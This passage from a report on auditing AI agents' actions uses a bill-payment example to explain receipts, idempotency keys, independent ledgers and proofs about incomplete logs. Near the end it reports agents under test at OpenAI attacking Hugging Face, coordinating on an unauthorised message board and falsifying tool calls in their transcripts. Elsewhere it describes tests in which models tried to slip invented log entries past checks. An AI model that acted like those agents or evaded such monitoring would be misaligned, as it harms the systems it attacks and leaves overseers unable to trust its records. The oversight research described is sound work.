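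The researchers ran these tests in a simulated world whose routes they had listed themselves, and they have not released the software for others to check. The method would work for the Hald payment only if the bank's website and programming interface shared one record of used keys.

A status query is safer than a repeated request if the manager has since withdrawn the approval, because a repeated request could still make the payment. The company asks the bank what happened to the request with that key. A reply of "settled" confirms that the payment went through, but "not found" doesn't necessarily mean that it never will, because the original request could arrive after the query. To rule that out, the bank has to enforce an expiry time on the request or promise to refuse that key from then on.

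Reconciliation compares the company's list of requests with the bank's list of transfers, usually at the end of a day or month. This can reveal requests that led to no transfer and transfers that nobody requested. Amounts and dates alone may not be enough to match the entries. If Hald's March and April bills were both for 4,800 euros, the auditor would need a reference that appears in both lists to tell which one the bank had paid.

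### Recording an unknown outcome

Until a query or reconciliation settles the matter, the accurate entry in the log is that the outcome is unknown. Zhu and Wang build this into their protocol, which reports one of three results:

- *Commit* means that every check passed and a valid receipt from the acting system matches the action.
- *Deny* means that a check failed before the acting system could do anything.
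- *Indeterminate* means that the acting system may have carried out the action, but no valid receipt is available.

Under this rule, a missing receipt after a possible commit never counts as a denial. If the company recorded the timed-out payment as denied, someone might reasonably approve the bill again, and Hald would be paid twice. The agent must look up the old ticket or key and may not submit an equivalent action as new. In 12 tests where the acting system carried out the action once but its receipt was missing, the software returned "indeterminate" every time.

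Zhu and Wang also prove that every reported commit corresponds to one verified receipt, and that tickets with the same key together produce at most one effect, even if the first receipt never arrives. The proof assumes that the acting system produces the effect and marks the key as used in one indivisible step, and that nobody can forge a receipt.

Their protocol keeps an effect in the history used for later decisions even if the receipt gets lost. A company with a daily payment limit could similarly count the unresolved 4,800 euros towards the limit until it learns that the bank did not pay.

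The unknown state also needs its own log entry. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would require a record on entry into every state that someone may later need to reason about. If the system made a record only when a payment ended, a payment that never ended would leave no trace. With a record on entry, the Hald log might read:

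```
14:05:14  REQUEST SENT     EUR 4,800 to account ending 17, key K81
14:05:44  OUTCOME UNKNOWN  no reply within 30 seconds
14:20:02  BANK STATUS      key K81 settled, bank entry 40,233
```

Between the second and third lines, the company's silence means the outcome is still unknown. B acknowledges that this silence doesn't show that anyone is trying to find out.

### What a receipt from the bank must contain

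B calls the system that performs an approved action the "effecting side". In Hald's case, this is the bank. The approving side never observes the effect, so a record it signs can show at most when somebody signed it.

Zhu and Wang specify what a receipt from the acting system must contain. The main items answer different doubts about the Hald payment.

| Item in the receipt | What it helps an auditor rule out |
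|---|---|
| Digest of the action | The bank made a different payment, for example to account 52 |
| Ticket and idempotency key | The receipt belongs to another payment of 4,800 euros to Hald |
| Digests of the state before and after | The bank replied without changing anything |
| Settlement status | The bank had only accepted the request |
| Sequence number that always rises | The bank made its transfers in a different order |

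The bank has to sign the receipt with a key that the company doesn't hold. If the dispatcher instead signs a note saying that the bank replied "success", the signature shows only what the dispatcher claims to have received. To use the state digests, the auditor also needs the account records the bank computed them from.

In Zhu and Wang's design and commit algorithm, the acting system stores the receipt in the same step as the effect, so the company can request another copy if the network loses the first.

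A company record and a bank receipt with matching digests show that the two sides agree about what happened. B calls this correspondence and distinguishes it from precedence, meaning that the decision came before the effect. To establish precedence without using clocks, the approving side can create an unpredictable value when it decides, and the bank can refuse to pay without that value. If the receipt contains the value, the payment must have come after the decision.

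Like a permit, the value must work only once and expire. If the records can't establish the order, the draft would require them to be labeled as showing correspondence only.

### Tests of signed receipts

Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, built and tested receipts for messages between agents of different organisations, such as a clinic that sends a claim to an insurer. The receiver signs a statement that it has admitted a particular message for processing under a named version of its policy. The researchers don't accept an HTTP status code or a successful transmission as a substitute. The receipt establishes the "accepted" stage but doesn't show whether the receiver carried out the request.

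The researchers used ten invented workflows, five sets of verification rules, and two modes, one that required a receipt and one that made it optional. The verifier accepted all 400 sets of unaltered evidence. The researchers then altered the evidence in 16 ways, for example by removing a receipt, using the wrong key, or attaching a validly signed receipt to another message, receiver or policy. The verifier rejected 1,500 of the 1,600 altered calls. It accepted the other 100, as intended, because they lacked a receipt in the mode that made receipts optional.

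These results show that the checks work as designed against alterations the researchers chose themselves and tested one at a time. They also suggest that a company should require receipts. When receipts were optional, the verifier rejected a bad receipt but accepted the same evidence without one, so someone could avoid rejection by deleting the bad receipt.

In a separate test of issuing receipts, the receiving software correctly refused 60 requests and signed no receipts for them. But in ten of those cases it logged the message before refusing it, so an auditor who treated an entry in the receiver's log as acceptance would have been wrong.

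### Comparing lasting changes with the approved result

A receipt may confirm the right payment but omit other changes the request caused. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an application approves changing an invoice from "pending" to "paid". The database makes the change and reports success, but one of its automatic rules also creates a notification that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, compares all lasting changes within a defined area with the changes the application approved.

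Let *A* be the approved changes and *E* the observed ones, with repeated changes counted separately. If the system can't establish that *E* is complete, the result is "indeterminate". Otherwise, the result is "exact" if *E* equals *A* and "diverged" if it doesn't. For invoice 4711, *E* contains the notification and *A* doesn't, so the result is "diverged".

With a database, EffectMatch can make this comparison before the changes become final:

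1. The application states the approved result before the agent acts.
2. EffectMatch checks that it can observe or block every known route to a lasting change.
3. It runs the command in a transaction and keeps the transaction open.
4. It collects all the changes, including those made by automatic rules, and compares them with the approved result.
5. It commits the transaction if the two match and cancels it otherwise.
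6. It saves the verdict, which later programs must read before they start work that depends on the result.

The company could use this method for its own ledger, but a bank is unlikely to hold a transfer open for a customer to inspect. For outside services, EffectMatch controls what the company sends and then reads back whatever the service makes available. If it finds a mismatch, it can stop work that depends on the action, but it can't undo the effect.

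Zhang and colleagues first tested three database tasks whose correct results they had worked out in advance. They introduced hidden extra changes, missing rows and altered values while leaving the submitted command unchanged. EffectMatch stopped all 27 faulty runs, while direct execution and a rule that checked only the command stopped none.

The researchers did the same for 12 tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. EffectMatch completed all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 wrong results, including a refund of 36 when the approved amount was 35. In another 27 runs, the researchers repeated a call without changing the final result, and EffectMatch rightly allowed these. A simpler method, which cancelled the work whenever a tool reported an error, blocked 12 of those 27 runs and accepted all 117 wrong results.

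A larger test covered 206 tasks, each run three times with a call left out and three times with a call repeated. Direct execution saved a wrong result in 354 of the 618 runs with a missing call and in 138 of the 618 with a repeated one. EffectMatch saved no wrong results in either set. The approved results came from earlier clean runs of the same tools, so the test shows that the comparison works but doesn't show whether companies can easily specify the right result in advance.

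Three set-ups with live language models also attempted six of the tasks. With EffectMatch, 51 of 54 runs initially saved the correct result. The other three succeeded after a change to the software that ends a run. On 18 simulated tasks, the median added time was about one millisecond. In a PostgreSQL database, checking the routes to lasting changes raised the median time for one operation from 13.29 to 29.13 milliseconds.

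The lost-reply problem can also arise inside a company's own systems. In 90 runs, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved the correct result but before it had saved the verdict. Programs that started later held back the work that depended on the result in all 90 runs, because they had no verdict confirming that it was correct.

### Changes that the comparison misses

EffectMatch can't detect changes outside the area it monitors. What it detects within that area depends on what it compares. If it compares only the state before and after, it misses a change that was later reversed. Comparing only a company's opening and closing bank balances, for example, would miss a wrong payment that was returned the same day. If it only counts writes to each table, it can't distinguish two imports of 200 customers that differ in one name.

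It may also be unclear who made a change. In a test with GitHub, a service for sharing software code, EffectMatch sent a request and then read back five fields of an issue (an entry in a project's task list). The fields matched in all 40 ordinary runs. In another 40 runs, the researchers changed the title by a different route, and the system detected every change. But reading the fields doesn't show whether the agent's request or somebody else changed the title. A bank statement would be more informative if it gave the company's key beside each transfer.

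GitHub was the only live outside service in these tests, and EffectMatch read data back from it instead of relying on a signed receipt. Zhu and Wang, and Alshammari and Bahsi, tested receipts only with their own software. Their results don't show that banks or cloud providers would issue receipts containing a customer's permit and a digest of the action. Without such receipts, a company could put the permit number in the payment's reference field. If the bank repeats that number on the statement, the auditor could match the transfer to the permit, but would have to compare the amount and account separately.

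Even a complete receipt wouldn't reveal whether the approval or a forged reminder had prompted the payment.

### When somebody reverses the payment

The first bank's receipt would also remain accurate if the money were later returned. Hald's bank might return it two days after the transfer, for example, because Hald has closed the account. The return needs its own record, with the date, the amount, the number of the original transfer and the party that started the return. An auditor checking in June whether the March bill is paid needs the bank's records up to June.

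If the company then wants to pay Hald at a new account, Zhang and colleagues' rule would require a new approval, because they treat any later retry or compensation as a separate effect. The new payment also needs a new idempotency key, because with the old key the bank could return the stored "success" from the first transfer without sending any money.

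## Who must write the record for an auditor to rely on it

A bank statement is good evidence about the Hald payment largely because the company under audit didn't write it. With only the company's own log, an auditor can check the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the company made them. A log is complete if every event of the relevant kind has an entry. A hash chain protects integrity, but it can't reveal an event that nobody entered.

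Entries can go missing by accident. OpenAI (2026) reports that it left out a setting while moving part of its API to a new service, and audit-log events for the migrated functions disappeared. The company had no alarm for a drop in events, and an unrelated fault had disrupted its other monitoring. It learned of the gap in February 2026, when customers complained. A hash chain over the entries that did arrive would not have revealed the gap, because those entries would still have passed verification.

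### What an auditor can't conclude from the agent's own records

Zhao examines how incomplete records affect claims such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone judges such a claim, it must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. For Hald's customer, the claim might be that every payment the agent made in March had the manager's approval for its payee, amount and account. The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

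The proofs use a simple model of who can falsify what.

- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action, but it never records an action that it didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records what passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records.
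- A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Zhao's lemma is closely related to Wang's criterion. If two possible histories leave the same records, but the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

The first corollary, on coverage, is that a sound rule never returns "supported" if every history could contain one more violation without changing the independent records that the rule reads. For example, suppose the auditor of the March payments has the agent's log and the approval system's log, but no bank statement.

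1. Take any history of March. If the claim is false in it, "supported" would be wrong, so a sound rule doesn't return it.
2. If the claim is true, imagine a second history that differs only in one extra payment of 700 euros, which nobody approved.
3. The agent's team leaves the extra payment out of its log, so that log is the same in both histories. The approval system's log is also the same, because no approval took place.
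4. The rule therefore reads identical records in two histories with opposite answers. By the lemma, it must return "undecidable".

Every history falls under step 1 or step 2, so the rule never returns "supported". With a complete bank statement, the argument fails at step 3, because the 700 euros would appear on it.

The corollary on authorisation uses the same reasoning. If only the agent's own interface records an approval, the same record could exist without any person having given it. If an independent approval record omits the account number, it can't show which account was approved. The last corollary, on integrity, covers entries that the audited party protects with signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints. None of these helps, because a payment left out of the record changes neither the entries nor the checkpoints.

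These results give necessary conditions, but an auditor who meets them may still lack support for the claim, for example if some payments went through a second bank.

### Why one exception can refute a claim

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than establishing it. Zhao proves that "contradicted" is correct in every possible history if the records show an action that the claim covers and a complete log of permits has no permit for that action. One unapproved transfer by the agent would refute the claim about March even if half of the other records were missing. To establish the claim, the auditor would have to rule out any further transfers, even after matching a thousand to approvals.

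The refutation still requires one record, the approval log, to be complete. A missing approval counts against the company only if the approval system would have logged it. If the agent's own log is the only evidence of the action, the refutation also assumes that the company never logs an action that didn't happen. That is plausible for a company with no reason to accuse itself, but faulty software might log a payment that it never sent.

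This asymmetry gives a dishonest company a reason to lose records, because without the approval log the verdict changes from "contradicted" to "undecidable". Zhao recommends that auditors report a lost log as a failure in its own right, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed evidence. Since the company chooses how to keep its logs, it seems fair to at least bar it from advertising claims that its logs can't support.

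### An email claim with five sets of evidence

In Zhao's worked example, the agent emails a document after a user clicks "confirm". Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent. The firm in the example says that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March 2026. A policy requires a permit for each of these emails, naming the recipient and the attachment's digest. A signed-in person must approve the permit before the agent sends the email. One permit may cover several documents for the same recipient.

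The agent writes one log, the server that issues permits writes another, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

| State | Evidence | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Claim undecidable | Records of the emails sent in March |
| B | All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment of one email | This email complies, but the claim still lacks support | A match for every other delivery in March |
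| C | The agent's log has a "confirm" click for another email, but the complete permit log has no permit for it | Claim contradicted | Evidence that the permit log was incomplete |
| D | The agent's log names no permit for a third email, and the permit log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email | A surviving copy of the lost log |
| E | The agent's signed and chained log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email | A gateway record of which program sent it |

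In state D, an auditor who reported a violation would be treating a gap in the records as proof of one. In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The permit server has no permit for that email. If the gateway identified the agent as the sender and the permit log was complete, the email would contradict the claim.

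The three writers are only partly independent of each other. The firm's identity team exports the permit log and its IT department exports the gateway log. This separation is enough if the auditor distrusts only the team that runs the agent. An auditor who suspects the whole firm would need a record from outside it, such as one from the recipients' mail servers. Zhao has not tested the method, but suggests doing so by planting known violations, deleting some records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

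### A log kept outside the agent's software

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested an independent record on coding agents. The log is usually written by the harness, the software that carries out a model's tool calls. The researchers used language models to examine 16 open-source agent frameworks and found none with a log that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Human annotators did not recheck this finding.

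The researchers then changed one harness so that it falsified its log while the agent was working. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a claim that every test had passed. The log's hash chain still verified in all 28 runs, because the harness computed the digests from the false entries.

Comparing the harness's log with a second log exposed all 28 falsifications. A separate program kept the second log, which the researchers call a ledger, and recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. An entry found only in the ledger is an omission from the harness's log, and an entry found only in the harness's log is an invention or an alteration.

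That was the easiest test, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. They later changed single entries in copies of other logs and checked each log by itself, as an auditor would.

| Test | Falsified logs detected | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harness falsifies its log during the run | 28 of 28 | None of 28 |
| Logs from new runs, in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
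| Runs with a third company's model, with the rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | None of 84 |

The second row makes the method look better than it is. The checks exempt some text that a harness may legitimately write itself, and the researchers added some of these exemptions after seeing these logs. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the checks flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. The third row is more convincing because the researchers had fixed every exemption before the runs.

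The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs with the third company's model, a widely used harness called SWE-agent left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved logs. When SWE-agent refused a reply, for example because it contained several calls at once, it recorded neither the reply nor the refusal, so a reader of the log would see no gap.

Reading the log more carefully is a poor substitute for a second record. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Human readers, judging each log by a majority vote of three, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

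To test whether an attacker who knows the rules could evade them, the researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add inventions that the checks would miss. The checks caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the log. After a one-line change to the rules, the checks caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but they also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs in one format.

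The point at which the second writer records events also matters. In 14 runs, the researchers arranged for the output of any failing test to be changed to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The ledger's record of messages therefore showed the false pass too. But the ledger had also recorded the exit code of the test process, which revealed the failure in all 11 runs where a test failed. If somebody altered the bank's reply before it reached the Hald agent, a record of the agent's messages would likewise be false, and the auditor would need the bank's own record.

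The method's checks don't examine the prompts that a harness records, so they could miss a forged approval, such as a message in which the manager approves the Hald payment. The method also assumes that the ledger's operator is honest. To test that assumption, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger byte for byte. The study covered five harnesses, one operator and 14 coding tasks of up to seven minutes, none of which involved a payment.

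### Declaring which records must exist, and by when

An auditor with two logs still needs to know which records to expect. If the Hald log contains no confirmation from the bank, the confirmation may be missing or not yet due, or the policy checker may have refused the payment, in which case the bank had nothing to confirm.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* that a company declare these expectations before an audit. Each expected record has an event that triggers it, a competent source, required contents and a deadline for reaching the auditor. The declaration also states which attempt at which action it covers, how far the account should extend and the cutoff date of the assessment. A record *q* with deadline *d* is due at cutoff *t* if its trigger has occurred and *d* ≤ *t*.

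The assessment has three possible results:

- *Incomplete* means that at least one due record is missing, and that the auditor has searched everywhere an acceptable version could be.
- *Complete within scope* means that the auditor has good grounds for believing that the list of due records is complete, and has an acceptable record for each.
- *Unknown* covers all other cases.

In the main example, an administrator's request disables an account that software uses in a cloud system. Seven records are due, including a status report by time 15 and the final result by time 30. The status report arrives at time 12 and gives the outcome as unknown. It meets the status requirement but doesn't count as the final result. At time 31 the final result is still missing, so the assessment is "incomplete". The final result arrives at time 40, and an assessment at time 41 returns "complete within scope"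 but still notes the missed deadline.

If the system had refused the request, only four records would have been required. The auditor needs evidence of the refusal itself, because later records could also be missing because somebody suppressed them.

For the Hald payment, the company could declare that the bank's confirmation must reach the auditor by noon the next day. A missing confirmation would then count as a gap even if nobody had noticed a problem. Such automatic checks might also have caught OpenAI's missing audit events before customers did.

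The method depends on who writes the declaration. A company that declares few duties can easily fulfil them all, and Wu and colleagues accept that "complete within scope" doesn't mean the scope was adequate. Complete records for one attempt to pay Hald don't rule out a second attempt. To rule one out, the auditor needs a complete list of attempts, which the agent's own log can't guarantee. The paper uses constructed examples and reports no trial on a real system.

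### No possible error, or reasonable assurance

Auditors faced these problems long before AI agents existed. According to Zhao's summary, ISA 315, an international standard on identifying risks of misstatement in financial accounts, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event has a record). To test completeness, auditors start from an outside source, such as a customer's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books. For the Hald payment, they would start from the bank statement and look for each transfer in the agent's log.

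ISAE 3000 covers assurance on matters other than historical financial accounts, so it applies more closely to a claim about an agent than ISA 315 does. ISA 315 helps an auditor decide what to test, while part of ISAE 3000 addresses the earlier decision of whether to accept the work. The practitioner asks whether there are suitable criteria and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. An auditor could therefore decline to assess the claim "our agent pays only approved bills" if the bank records were unavailable.

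Zhao borrows this structure but not auditors' usual standard of proof. Auditors usually aim for reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence that leaves some risk of error, whereas a sound rule must never be wrong in any history that fits the model.

Under the lower standard, an auditor can check a sample. Suppose the auditor picks 300 of the company's 10,000 payments at random and finds a proper approval for each. If 1% or more of all payments lacked one, the auditor would find no missing approvals in such a sample less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 100 payments lacked a proper approval. This conclusion applies only to the list the auditor sampled from, so if that list came from the agent's log, it doesn't cover payments that the log omits.

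Reasonable assurance therefore relaxes the need to examine every payment more than the need for a complete list. An auditor might accept the company's own list after testing that the dispatcher can't send a request without logging it, because an unlogged payment would then be unlikely, though still possible. Zhao's rule would still return "undecidable" if the independent records couldn't rule out such a payment.

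It seems best to use "prove" in its strict sense for the reasoning and in its weaker sense for the premises. If the bank's statement and the approval log are accurate and complete, an auditor can deduce from them with certainty whether the company paid an unapproved bill. The auditor can have evidence that these records are accurate and complete, but can't be certain of it. An auditor who writes "proved" in a report should therefore name the records they assume to be sound.

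### What investigators could reconstruct after the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents under test at OpenAI left unusually extensive records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes reconstructing the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a more detailed account from the company, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The investigators recovered these actions from the agent's logs on another system it had used, and compared them with Hugging Face's own logs. The figure counts the actions they were "able to recover", so the agent may have taken more.

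An outside investigation did estimate how much of the record was missing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. METR believes its transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts seemed to be missing a small amount of activity, and an unknown share ended too early.

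METR also estimates that about 7% of the surviving transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. The cases it found were small and obvious. It found no transcript that an agent had edited afterwards, but could not rule this out.

The investigators were independent of OpenAI, but most of their records came from the company. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and attested that it had not redacted them. An earlier message board was lost when OpenAI replaced the system that held it, so METR had to rely on the word of OpenAI, the audited party in Zhao's terms, that no critical steps were missing from that period.

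Separately kept records connected the two companies' investigations. OpenAI reports that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after detecting the break-in to its systems. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The match was persuasive because neither company had written its records to agree with the other's.

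Together, these records let investigators establish the general course of the attack with considerable confidence. They would be weaker evidence that the agents did nothing else, because the missing tenth could include other actions.

### Privacy, retention and collusion

Every independent record is another copy of information that somebody may want to keep private. Dai and colleagues' ledger holds the full text of every message to and from the model. For a payment agent, that could include customers' bank details and private correspondence. The ledger also takes up space. On the runs with the third company's model, it needed at least 1.08 times as much as the logs it checked, and it took up 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers stored. Storage is cheap, so the privacy risk is probably the bigger drawback.

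Zhao recommends that a second record hold only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For example, a gateway could store the recipient and a digest of each attachment, but not the attachment itself. This works for questions the company has foreseen, but an investigator could not later tell from the digest whether the agent had disclosed a customer's address.

Different retention periods can also undo the benefit of having two writers. Suppose the bank keeps its records for years, but the company deletes its approval log after six months. If somebody disputes the Hald payment in the tenth month, the auditor can show that the money moved but not that the manager had approved it. Wu and colleagues point out that a record may have arrived on time and then expired, so its absence today doesn't mean it never existed. It makes sense for both writers to keep their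 records for the same length of time, at least until the deadline for disputes has passed.

Two writers can also collude. Zhao's proofs assume that independent writers are honest, so they don't cover a finance department and an IT department that agree to hide a payment. Their logs would match, and the auditor would see nothing wrong. The same can happen without collusion if one person can alter both logs through a shared administrator account, or if both logs draw on the same source of data. For example, if the second log copies its entries from the first, it repeats every omission.

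Adding a writer from another organisation makes collusion harder. This is easier to arrange for payments, because the bank already keeps a record to balance its accounts and Hald keeps one to check whether the 4,800 euros arrived. When an agent edits an internal file or reads a mailbox, there may be no outside record, so the company would have to set up a second writer and persuade the auditor that company staff can't control that writer.
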